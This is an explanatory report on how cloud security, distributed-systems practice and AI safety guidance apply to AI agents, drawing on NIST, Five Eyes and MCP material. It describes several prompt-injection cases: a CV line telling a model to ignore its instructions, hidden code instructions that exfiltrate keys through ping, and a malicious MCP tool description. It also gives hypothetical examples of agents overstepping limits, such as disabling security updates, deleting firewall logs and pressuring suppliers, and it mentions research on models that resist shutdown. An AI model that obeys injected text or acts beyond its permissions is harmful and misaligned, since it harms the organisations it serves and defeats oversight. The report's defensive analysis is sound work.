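# Security frameworks for AI agents: how cloud security, distributed-systems practice and AI safety guidance apply

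## What are AI agents, and what makes them hard to secure?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools to pursue a goal. A tool is a program or service that the agent can call, such as a database query, an email sender or a payment interface. Several agents that exchange messages, share data or delegate tasks to one another form a multi-agent system. Organisations mostly secure agents with guidance written for ordinary programs, computer networks or single AI models. It is still unclear how much of that guidance applies to agents, especially when several act together.

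Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, writes that "AI agent" has no rigorous definition yet and that products under the name differ a good deal. They can all act, however. A chatbot produces text for a person to read, while an agent can also send an email or pay a bill.

### The parts of an agent, and one cycle of its work

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public for advice on agent security. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as having at least one generative AI model and surrounding software that gives the model tools. Anthropic's reply divides the system into four layers: the model, the tools, the "harness" (the software that runs the model in a loop) and the environment (the computer or container in which all this runs, and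 the limits on its files and network access).

An agent also has instructions and memory. The instructions are the text in which a developer and a user describe the job. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) divides memory into four types: the current conversation, a store that lasts for one session, a permanent store, and learned habits of tool use.

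An agent might, for example, answer suppliers' questions about unpaid invoices. When a supplier emails, the harness combines the developer's instructions, a description of each tool, some notes from memory and the email into one long text. The model processes this text and produces more text, either a reply or a request, in a fixed format, to look up an invoice by its number. If it is a request, the harness checks that the agent may use that tool, in some designs asks a person to confirm, and runs the query. It then adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer.

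The model never accesses the database directly. It only writes requests, which have no effect until the harness and a tool carry them out. Anthropic therefore concludes that if an attacker's text fools the model, the mistake may do little harm in a tightly restricted environment with few tools, but can be serious if the agent has wide access to files and a store of passwords. Anthropic says that most security testing nevertheless concentrates on the model.

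### How agents connect to tools

Developers used to write a separate connection for every data source. In November 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented an open standard, MCP, to replace these separate connections. The owner of a database or service runs an MCP server, which offers tools, and the AI application contains an MCP client, which calls them. MCP's maintainers compare it to a USB-C port, one kind of socket for many devices.

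NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guide from the US National Security Agency, uses a travel assistant to show the path of a request. A user asks for a trip abroad. The model turns this into structured requests, the client translates them into MCP messages, and the server matches each message to a tool. The tools look up airports, visa rules and flights, and their results travel back the same way. In Model Context Protocol (2026), the protocol's maintainers give a short sample message for the July 2026 version. It contains an operation (call a tool), a tool (search) and a search term (otters). It also includes the client's name and the protocol version, because in the new version the protocol itself keeps no session between requests. The maintainers report nearly half a billion downloads a month of the main developer kits.

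MCP also adds to what the model reads. Each tool's owner writes a description of it, which the model uses to choose among tools. The owner can often change a tool after the user has approved it, without asking again. The NSA recounts a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious MCP server to an agent that already had access to a user's WhatsApp messages. The server presented a harmless description at installation, switched to a malicious one after its second use, and got the agent to expose the messages.

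### What changes with several agents

In a multi-agent system, each agent gets some of its input from other agents. A coordinating agent may hand a subtask to a specialist, two agents may share a store of notes, and some systems let an agent create ("spawn") sub-agents while it works.

When agent A delegates a task to agent B, it is unclear which of A's permissions B should get, and whether B should pass on A's credentials if it then calls agent C. Anthropic describes this problem as unsolved and reports that companies in regulated industries are asking for answers. Shared memory can delay the damage from an attack. An attacker plants a false statement in a document, an agent saves it during routine work, and a later action relies on it, long after any scan of the original document. Because the memory is shared, the agent that acts on the statement may not be the one that read the document.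 Sub-agents can also join or leave the system while it runs, so an inventory made at launch can be out of date within hours.

Text can also become more trusted as it passes from one agent to another. Anthropic expects a parent agent to give more weight to a sub-agent's report than to a raw web page, so an attacker's words carry more weight if they get into the report. But splitting up the work can also help security. If one agent reads untrusted pages in isolation, a successful attack on that agent reaches less of the system.

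### Controls, baselines and least privilege

A control is a specific technical or organisational safeguard, such as encrypting a disk or requiring a second signature on large payments. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 catalogues controls for information systems in general. A baseline is the set of controls that a system of a given risk level should have. A framework is a method for working out which risks matter and which controls address them. A standard sets requirements precise enough for someone to check whether a system meets them. Writers use "framework" and "standard" loosely, and many would call the NIST catalogue a framework.

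Least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the permissions its task needs, is easy to get slightly wrong. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, describes a case from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent needed a person's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not for "ping", which checks whether another computer responds. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and put them into the address that it pinged. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker.

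Most of the controls that people now propose for agents come from three bodies of guidance. Cloud security provides catalogues of security controls and ways for users and programs to prove their identity over a network. Distributed-systems engineering provides methods, such as voting among copies of a service, that keep the service working when some of its computers fail or send false messages. AI safety guidance provides tests, risk thresholds and oversight procedures, mostly for individual AI models.

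### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The hidden instructions in the Claude Code case are an example of prompt injection, in which text placed in an agent's input makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker doesn't need access to the system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application. The model treats that line as an instruction instead of as part of the material it was given to assess.

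The confused deputy problem explains why this matters more once the model has tools. A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler (a program that translates code) at a company that rented out computer time. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging notes. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging notes. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the notes replaced the billing records.

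Hardy found no fault with the code that wrote the notes, which had been correct when it was written. The problem was that the compiler had authority from both the user and the company, and no way to state which it was using for a given file. An agent that reads a stranger's email with its owner's permissions is in much the same position.

### The procurement agent

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a 2026 guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies of the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand), combines these pieces in an invented example.

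An organisation sets up an agent to approve purchases and correspond with vendors. For convenience, it gives the agent broad access to the financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs without checking them. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow that had looked low-risk.

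The attacker can use that tool to do anything the agent is permitted to do. With carefully worded requests, the attacker gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do, and no alert goes off. The logs look legitimate because they show a trusted agent using permissions it had, so the organisation discovers the fraud late.

The agencies don't explain how control of the tool becomes control of the agent. Prompt injection is a likely route, because a tool's output goes straight into the model's input. As Anthropic points out, a compromised tool can therefore send instructions as well as bad data. The tool's low rating was probably reasonable for the tool on its own, but it didn't reflect the permissions of the agent that would read the tool's output. Like Hardy's operating system, the logs identify the program that made the request but not the person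 it served.

### Four assumptions

Much of the existing guidance assumes that programs follow fixed logic, that instructions and data are separate, that components fail independently, and that a person can review what matters. These four assumptions held well enough for most earlier systems, but each is doubtful for agents, for a different reason.

An agent's permissions are hard to set in advance because its behavior isn't fixed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that the developer of an Android app can choose its permissions once because the app does a fixed set of jobs. An agent receives its job in ordinary language, and the job can change halfway through. The same prompt can also lead to different actions on different days, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners attribute to randomness in the model and changes in its context and surroundings. Anthropic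 gives the example of an agent without email access that discovers it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. No attacker is involved and no component is broken, but whoever granted access to the calendar did not think of it as a way to send messages.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input. David C argues that language models have no such separation. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whether it came from the developer or a stranger. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. Chaining agents together adds to the problem because, as the NSA warns, one agent's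 output can work as instructions to the next.

A second opinion is useful because it is independent of the first. Suppose three reviewers each miss one bad payment in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, a majority misses 2.8% of bad payments (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028). If they all miss the same ones, the majority misses 10%, and two of the reviewers add nothing. Language models often make mistakes on the same cases, according to *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026).

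*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) gives an idea of the size of the effect. In simulated betting markets with 50 questions, the errors of AI forecasters had an average correlation of about 0.68 between runs of the same model. By the usual formula, N forecasters whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ten are equivalent to 10 / 7.12, or about 1.4. A market of ten agents got 67.6% of the questions right, compared with 70.2% for a single agent, a difference within the margin of error. The exact figure may not carry over from forecasting to checking payments. Agents can also fail in sequence, when one invents a fact and later ones accept it.

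Human review is difficult because an agent may take hundreds of actions in a session. Anthropic warns of "consent fatigue", in which users get used to clicking "approve" and stop checking what they are approving. The Five Eyes agencies add that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that their logs are often so long and repetitive that reviewers struggle to find the entries that matter. Asking for more approvals does not obviously help. Anthropic observes that if a person must approve every step, much of the efficiency is lost and the person might as well do the task directly.

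## Who writes security guidance for agents, and is it new or adapted?

Most security guidance for agents comes from government cyber agencies, standards bodies and industry groups, and most of it adapts older documents. People in the field disagree about whether adaptation is enough. The replies to NIST's request for advice, which include more than 80 substantive comments, record that disagreement well.

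### NIST's request for information

The request came from a centre inside NIST, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models and helps industry write voluntary standards. NIST published it on 8 January 2026 and took comments until 9 March. The request asked about risks that come from the model, leaving aside flaws that agents share with other software, such as weak login systems. NIST named three such risks. Attackers can feed harmful data to a model during training or use. Someone can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. A model that nobody has tampered with can also damage security, for example by exploiting a loophole in its goal.

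The request covered only agents whose actions cause lasting changes outside the agent system. NIST did not want comments on ordinary chatbots, or on criminals who use agents to attack others. It marked nine questions as priorities for respondents with little time. In one of them, NIST asked which existing security frameworks matter most for agents, how widely companies follow them, and where established practice might be wrong for agents. A question about threats that affect multi-agent systems but not single agents was not among the nine. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a Technology Policy Institute guide to the filings, shows that at least six filings answered it specifically, including OpenAI's and Hugging Face's.

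NIST promised in *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* that the comments would inform voluntary guidelines. In February, before the comment period closed, CAISI also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the initiative aims for people to adopt agents with confidence, and for agents to act securely for their users and work smoothly with other systems. It is a programme of work and does not give companies a set of controls to apply. NIST has also worked on overlays, which adapt its control baselines to particular kinds of AI system, and on identity, which Booth (2026) discusses in the blog post *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

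### From "AI" to "super intelligence"

US federal documents from the last months of 2026 use "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence" (AI). President Trump told federal agencies to make this change in an executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Dickey, a lawyer writing for the privacy association IAPP, explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents but not to statutes. The order uses the existing legal definition of AI and doesn't require anyone to rewrite older documents or contracts. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of SI.

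The new wording is easy to misread because "superintelligence" in the technology industry usually means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). In October 2026, NIST and two other agencies defined "SI agent" in almost the same words NIST had used for AI agents in January. The definition would cover something as ordinary as an agent that answers suppliers' questions about invoices.

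Agencies have applied the change unevenly. Giella found both terms on State Department and Department of Energy pages. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a general page about AI, predates the order by nine years but now has the new title.

The standards centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. NIST's web page for it is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its work seems to have changed much less than its name. The U.S. Department of Commerce had asked CAISI to look for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems and to represent the United States on international standards, and the centre's list of tasks still includes both, with "SI" in place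 of "AI".

Document numbers have changed too, which matters to anyone searching for the latest version. NIST's 2025 classification of attacks on machine learning was numbered NIST AI 100-2, but the draft of the next edition, which has the same title, is numbered SP 2400-102.

### The other authors

The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies wrote the Five Eyes guide that contains the procurement example. The partners are the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

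Outside government, two organisations publish widely used lists of threats. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, has a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The Five Eyes agencies recommend both organisations' material, but warn that existing lists concentrate on language models and may miss attacks unique to agents. The OWASP list they name in this warning is the older one for language model applications. They mention the newer agent list only as further reading.

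In 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published MAESTRO, a method for finding threats to agent systems layer by layer. The formal standards bodies have mostly written about AI in general. ISO/IEC 42001, from the international standards organisation ISO and its sister body IEC, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, and ETSI, a European standards body, has baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. The IETF, which writes technical standards for the internet, is responsible for OAuth 2.0, which lets a program act for a user without having the user's password. The Five Eyes agencies mention OAuth among the things an organisation might set up before it introduces agents.

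US agencies also published two important documents in autumn 2026. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten practices for handling agents that do not act as intended. NIST (2026) released the draft classification of attacks on 9 November.

| Document | Date | Main audience | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
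| Request for information, NIST | January 2026 | Agent developers, deployers and security researchers | Closed; a consultation with no requirements |
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, Australian Signals Directorate and partners | May 2026 | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Final; voluntary |
| *Key Practices*, NIST, NSA and CISA | October 2026 | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents | Version 1.0; voluntary |
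| Classification of attacks (SP 2400-102), NIST | November 2026 | People who design, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems | Draft; comments until 18 December |
| *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, OWASP | 2026 edition | Developers and security teams | Final; voluntary |
| ATLAS, MITRE | Updated continually | Security teams | In use; voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | Organisations that build or use AI | Final; voluntary, with certification |

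None of these documents binds a private company by itself, but Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that voluntary frameworks rarely stay voluntary in effect. They expect courts in negligence cases to treat a published NIST standard as a measure of reasonable care, and federal buyers and insurers to write it into their requirements. If that happens, the choice of technical design will also affect competition. For example, several companies are promoting their own methods of agent identity, and a company whose method became the standard would have a lasting advantage. Wallsten and Oh Lam see little sign so far that one group of firms controls the process, because the filings come from so many parts of the industry. ACT, an association of app developers, was the only respondent they found that raised the competition problem directly. It warned that rules written with the largest cloud companies in mind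 could shut out small developers.

### The Five Eyes guide

The Five Eyes agencies sort agent risks into five categories and illustrate each with an invented case. The case for privilege risks is a procurement agent with excessive permissions.

Their example of design and configuration risks is an agent that sorts customer support requests. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without reviewing its permissions, and the system checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who takes over the component can then use the old approvals to reach sensitive account functions. Because this agent is poorly isolated from the others, the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

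Behaviour risks are cases in which an agent acts unexpectedly or lets someone exploit it. For example, an agent with the goal of keeping a system running might turn off security updates because they require a restart. In another example, an agent that installs software patches can write to any part of the company's computers. When a malicious employee asks it to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, it does both.

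Structural risks come from the connections between agents. In the agencies' example, a small coordination flaw makes a group of agents keep replanning and handing unclear tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some agents fail and invent results, and others accept those results as true. An agent then picks a malicious tool, which sends instructions back into the group. The last category, accountability risks, covers cases such as a wrong payment that several agents approved. Each agent made one small decision, and no one can tell from the scattered logs which decision caused the error.

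The categories overlap. The agencies place the deleted firewall logs under behaviour, but the agent could delete them only because it had permission to and the system accepted the request from someone outside the privileged IT group. Hardy's compiler had much the same problem. A company that treated the deletion as a behaviour problem might look for a better model when it mainly needed tighter permissions.

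The recommended practices follow the life of a system:

- **Design**, mainly for developers: give each agent its own cryptographic identity, keep a register of agents, and refuse access to any agent that is not on it.
- **Development**, for developers and vendors: test agents in isolated environments, have people attack them on purpose, and allow only approved tools.
- **Deployment**, for vendors and operators: start with little access and autonomy, and expand them as evaluations justify it.
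- **Operation**, also for vendors and operators: monitor what agents do, and require a person's approval for actions that are hard to reverse. The designers or operators decide which actions those are, not the agent.

A security engineer would recognise most of this guidance, because registers, approved lists, isolation and short-lived credentials are older than AI agents. A smaller group of practices is specific to agents. The agencies want operators to compare an agent's current goals with the approved ones, and to test whether the agent can get around its own safeguards. They also want tool descriptions in a standard, neutral format, because models are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

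The agencies' most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Until standards and testing methods mature, they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise being able to undo an action over efficiency. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may carry less risk.

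This advice does not fit well with other parts of the guide. The agencies observe that agents already work in critical infrastructure and defence, and they recommend a procedure for high-stakes actions in which several agents must agree before a person approves. Perhaps they expect some organisations to use agents for more than low-risk tasks despite the advice. The procedure also has a weakness, because the agencies do not require the agents to run on different models, so their errors may not be independent.

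### Extend the existing frameworks, or add something new?

NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that commenters widely agreed that agents bring new threats, that worries about security are holding back adoption, and that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adaptation. This leaves open how much adaptation agents need, and whether the term "security" is broad enough to cover everything that can go wrong.

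According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the most common position in the filings was that NIST should extend its existing guidance. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi, the trade associations ITI and USTelecom, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, all asked for agent-specific additions to NIST's control catalogue, its Cybersecurity Framework, its AI Risk Management Framework and its guidance on secure software development. Trade associations also wanted the additions to be voluntary and not too prescriptive.

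The Five Eyes agencies argue more fully for extending existing frameworks. AI systems run on ordinary hardware, software and networks, so they face many of the same attacks as other systems. As organisations build AI into more of their work, it becomes harder to tell AI risks from other security risks. A separate discipline would still have to distinguish them, and an attacker could move between the two. Within existing frameworks, an organisation can use the identity systems, monitoring and incident procedures it already has.

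Companies that already follow NIST's frameworks also have a commercial reason to prefer extending them, since they would have less to change. That doesn't make the argument for extension wrong, and CSET has no such stake. But the argument shows only that agents need ordinary controls, not that those controls are enough.

Several supporters of existing frameworks concede that these have gaps when applied to agents. Microsoft and Anthropic told NIST that federal definitions of a security incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. Most incident rules cover people who got in without permission, whereas an authorised agent already has it. The Five Eyes agencies acknowledge that governance designed for people does not always work for agents, and that examining components one at a time is insufficient because many risks come from how they interact. Some of what cybersecurity lacks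 may already exist in safety engineering. The agencies propose System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from that field associated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts start with the losses an organisation wants to avoid, map which parts of the system control which others, and ask how each command could become unsafe. For the procurement agent, they would ask when "approve payment" is dangerous and who could stop it, even if every component worked as designed.

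Other respondents emphasised how different agents are. Mackoul (2026) writes in *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence*, a post about the response to NIST from the Computing Community Consortium, which represents computing researchers in the United States, that securing agents is in many ways "fundamentally different" from past cybersecurity challenges. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked NIST to address "deeper security and trustworthiness issues", and its references include research on models that resist being shut down. Researchers at Princeton raised reliability, which can be a problem even without an attacker. They argued that critical infrastructure needs systems that work 99.9% to 99.999% of the time, a standard that agents do not yet reach.

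The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) contains the sharpest criticism of NIST's approach, calling it "dangerously incomplete" because a technically secure agent can still do catastrophic harm through its behaviour that no infrastructure control would prevent. The Box Commons wants NIST to recognise behavioural safety as its own security domain. It cites court rulings, state laws and insurers' decisions to exclude AI from their policies as evidence that other institutions already treat behaviour as a separate risk. The Box Commons builds credentials for agent safety, so it would benefit from the change it proposes.

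The criticism is partly unfair to NIST, which did ask about untampered models that pursue the wrong goals, but only as a threat to confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three properties that information security traditionally protects. Suppose an invoice agent with the goal of reducing costs learns to pressure small suppliers into accepting less than the company owes them. No data leaks, no record is altered without permission and every system stays online. A security team that followed its framework exactly would have nothing to report. One could reasonably answer that this is a matter for managers and contract law, and that a security framework covering every kind of bad behaviour would be too vague to check. But each department might then assume that another one is responsible for the agent.

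The number of filings on each side doesn't show the balance of expert opinion. Most of the filings that Wallsten and Oh Lam index come from companies and trade associations, and the index leaves out those from the Future of Life Institute, The Box Commons and the Computing Community Consortium. "Most common" therefore means only most common among the indexed filings.

NIST has so far mainly extended its existing work, adding some new parts where the old ones did not fit. The November draft keeps the title of the 2025 classification but concentrates on attacks on agents and adds an index of these attacks. In the October practices, NIST, NSA and CISA build on the Cybersecurity Framework and NIST's existing guide to incident response. They also define a new kind of event, the "control incident", in which an agent breaks its operator's limits by taking significant actions that neither the operator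 nor an attacker told it to take. This definition partly answers the complaint from Microsoft and Anthropic. However, the agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They say only that the practices "may also apply" to organisations that deploy such agents, so the practices are not aimed at a company that buys an ordinary invoice agent.

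## How are cloud security controls being adapted to agents?

So far, cloud security controls are being adapted mostly through added notes. NIST is keeping the controls it wrote for ordinary information systems and explaining how to apply them to AI. By early December 2026, it had published sample notes for predictive AI, such as models that forecast when a machine will break down, but none for agents. A company that wants to apply these controls to a team of agents must therefore do much of the adapting itself. Some controls need hardly any changes, while others depend on assumptions that don't hold for agents.

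### How a control catalogue works

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually known as SP 800-53, covers threats including hostile attacks, human error and natural disasters. It groups its controls into 20 families with two-letter codes, such as AC for access control and CM for configuration management. AC-6 is the control for least privilege. Many controls have blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to review permissions, and enhancements that add stricter or more specific requirements.

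Organisations don't apply the whole catalogue. An organisation first rates its system as low, moderate or high impact, according to how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. The rating determines the baseline, which is the starting set of controls. The organisation then tailors the baseline by filling in values the controls leave open, dropping controls that don't apply and adding others. An overlay is a set of tailoring decisions already made for a whole class of systems. NIST has overlays for supply-chain risk and for sensitive but unclassified government information.

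An agent that only looks up invoices might rate as low impact. If it can also pay them, a moderate rating is more likely, even if the model is the same.

### Who is responsible for what

Cloud providers and their customers divide security duties, an arrangement known as shared responsibility. The provider secures the buildings, the hardware and the software that keeps each customer's systems and data separate. A customer who rents a virtual computer has to update its operating system, while a customer who rents a finished application leaves that to the provider. In both cases, the customer decides who may use its data and for what.

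An agent can involve more companies. The invoice agent might run on one company's cloud, use a second company's model and a third company's agent software, and call an accounting tool from a fourth. Applying ordinary cloud practice would give roughly this division:

| Part | Supplier's main duties | Customer's main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform | Secure the data centres and keep customers apart | Configure accounts, networks and storage |
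| Model | Protect and test the model, and announce changes | Decide whether it suits the task, and retest after changes |
| Agent software | Enforce permissions, isolate sub-agents and keep logs | Set permissions and decide which actions need approval |
| Tools | Secure the code and describe each tool accurately | Approve each tool and limit what it can reach |

One attack can pass through all four parts. For example, a tool might return a document with hidden instructions, the model might follow them, and the agent software might then make a payment that its settings allow. Each supplier could reasonably argue that its part worked as designed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to define legal accountability and ownership of risk in their policies, but leave the organisations to work out how to divide these responsibilities.

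The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix extends its older matrix for cloud services. Version 1.0, from July 2025, has 243 control objectives in 18 domains and identifies which parties may be responsible for each objective. It treats the cloud provider, the model provider, the company that combines models and tools into a service, and the application provider as separate roles. This helps a customer see which duties nobody has accepted. This division of responsibility works less well if an agent can find and connect to a new tool while running, because the tool's owner becomes a supplier without a contract. Companies that must follow several control catalogues can also use OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, which links 51 generative AI vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks.

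### NIST's overlay project

NIST (2025) announced its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) in August 2025, with a concept paper that proposed five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems and controls for AI developers. According to ExecutiveGov, one example of an agent in the paper is an office assistant that creates calendar entries. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes single agents and multi-agent systems in almost the same words, except that the agents in a multi-agent system also coordinate their actions. The description does not mention delegation or sub-agents. The overlays will be voluntary.

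The project is behind its early schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline for predictive AI instead. It planned to issue drafts of the first two volumes, an overview and the predictive AI overlay, by the end of June. In October, it renamed the project COSIS, replacing "AI" with "super intelligence". In early December, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered only the concept paper and the January outline. The last of the five volumes will cover both single agents and multi-agent systems, and NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

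In the outline, NIST plans to start with its classification of attacks on AI, match each attack to controls, and then tailor the controls to the use case. NIST assumes that the organisation already has the moderate baseline in place, and asked reviewers whether that was reasonable. A small company without the baseline would get limited help from an overlay that lists only the AI-specific changes.

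The outline includes 11 sample controls, six of which would be additions to the moderate baseline. NIST left the requirement itself unchanged in all 11. In one, it filled in a blank so that organisations would scan for vulnerabilities when they deploy a system, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at other intervals based on risk. In the other ten, it changed only the discussion, which explains how to apply the control. NIST also listed another 48 candidates and invited proposals for entirely new controls.

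At least one of the notes would be risky to copy into an agent overlay. For the control on detecting unauthorised commands, NIST recommends checking incoming data for system commands, much as programmers check for SQL injection. This check could work for a predictive model that only returns a score, but it cannot reliably find every malicious instruction sent to an agent, because language models do not keep instructions and data apart.

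### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is less specific than the agency's control catalogue. It lists outcomes, such as keeping an inventory of software, under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Each organisation chooses the controls to achieve them. Katerina Megas, who leads work on an AI version of the framework, told MeriTalk that workshop participants found the framework useful but also wanted guidance on specific controls, which the overlays are meant to provide.

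In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) suggest a priority from 1 to 3 and give advice for each outcome in the framework. The advice covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. They also list related SP 800-53 controls. The December 2025 text is a preliminary draft. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026 and held three working sessions in April and May. By mid-November, NIST's page for the project, under the new name *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as reviewing comments.

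The draft gives least privilege (AC-6) for AI systems the top priority. Megas and colleagues explain that these systems can interact in complex and unpredictable ways and may need new permission policies. They do not write those policies, so AC-6 is a good control to work through in full.

### Least privilege for a planner and its sub-agents

AC-6 applies least privilege to users and the programs that act for them. Suppose an ordinary cloud service lets suppliers check whether the company has paid an invoice. Its code runs one fixed query, so the developer can list exactly what it needs: read access to a few columns of one table. An assessor can compare this list with the service's actual permissions and ask its owner about any extra ones. The assessor can then try to change a record with the service's credentials, which should fail. At the moderate baseline, the organisation must also review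 privileges periodically.

In its predictive AI outline, NIST says that least privilege applies to machines as well as people, and mentions AI agents by name. It suggests separate identities for training pipelines, running models and monitoring agents, and expects their permissions to change over time. The stated aim is to make sure that only the right people can use the model, but for agents, what the model itself can use also matters.

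Now suppose the company has a planner agent that handles disputed invoices. For each dispute, it creates one sub-agent to read the supplier's emails, another to compare the invoice with orders and delivery records, and a third to draft a payment. AC-6 still applies, since they all act for the company. However, nobody can list a sub-agent's permissions before the planner creates it, and the sub-agent will probably be gone by the time of a periodic review.

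One simple rule is that a sub-agent may have only permissions that its parent, the planner, already has. But the planner then needs every permission that any of its sub-agents might need. It also reads all their reports, including the one based on the supplier's emails, so the agent with the most permissions would be exposed to text from outsiders. It seems safer for the planner to have no direct access to financial records, and to request access for its sub-agents from a separate permission service.

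A version of AC-6 for this planner could read:

- For each type of job, a named employee sets the maximum access that all the agents on the job may have between them.
- A permission service outside the agents gives each sub-agent only the access that its role requires, for one dispute, and records which agent requested it.
- Access ends when the subtask ends, or after 15 minutes if that is sooner.
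- No agent can change its own access, raise the maximum or lend its access to another agent.
- A sub-agent that reads outside text cannot draft payments, and only a person can release one.

Several of these rules follow advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. They recommend a central point that checks every request, time limits on delegated authority, and a record of each grant. They also recommend forbidding agents to change their own privileges and separating agents that read from agents that act.

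The limit on combined access matters because the agents can do harm together even if each has little access. The email reader might report a false bank account number from an attacker, and the payment agent might use it, without either agent exceeding its permissions. A limit that allows payments only to bank accounts already on file would stop this particular fraud.

The hardest part is deciding what a role requires. The permission service could use a fixed table, which is easy to check but can't cover unexpected tasks. A second model could judge each request more flexibly, but an attacker might fool it too. A fixed table is probably adequate for invoice disputes because the same few subtasks recur. For a general office assistant, a company might set the maximum so high that the control would achieve little.

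An assessor could check most of the rewritten control. For a sample of finished disputes, the permission service's records should show that every sub-agent received a grant within the maximum and with an end time. If agents rarely use some of the access they receive, the maximum is probably too high. The assessor could also replace the planner's model with a short script that requests more than the task needs, such as salary records, other suppliers' files and a longer time limit. The service should refuse each request. Unlike a model, the script makes the same requests every time, and it represents the worst case, in which an attacker fully controls the planner.

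These checks would show whether the limits hold, but not whether the agents do good work within them. For example, an agent that sent the right supplier a payment draft for the wrong amount would still comply with AC-6.

### Inventory

CM-8, the inventory control, requires an organisation to keep an accurate list of a system's components and to update it at set intervals. Periodic updates suit servers, which may last for years, but can miss short-lived agents. Suppose the planner handles 400 disputes a day and creates three sub-agents for each dispute, and each sub-agent exists for two minutes. The planner would create 108,000 sub-agents in 90 days, but on average only 1.7 would exist at any moment (1,200 × 2 minutes ÷ 1,440 minutes in a day), so a quarterly count would miss nearly all of them.

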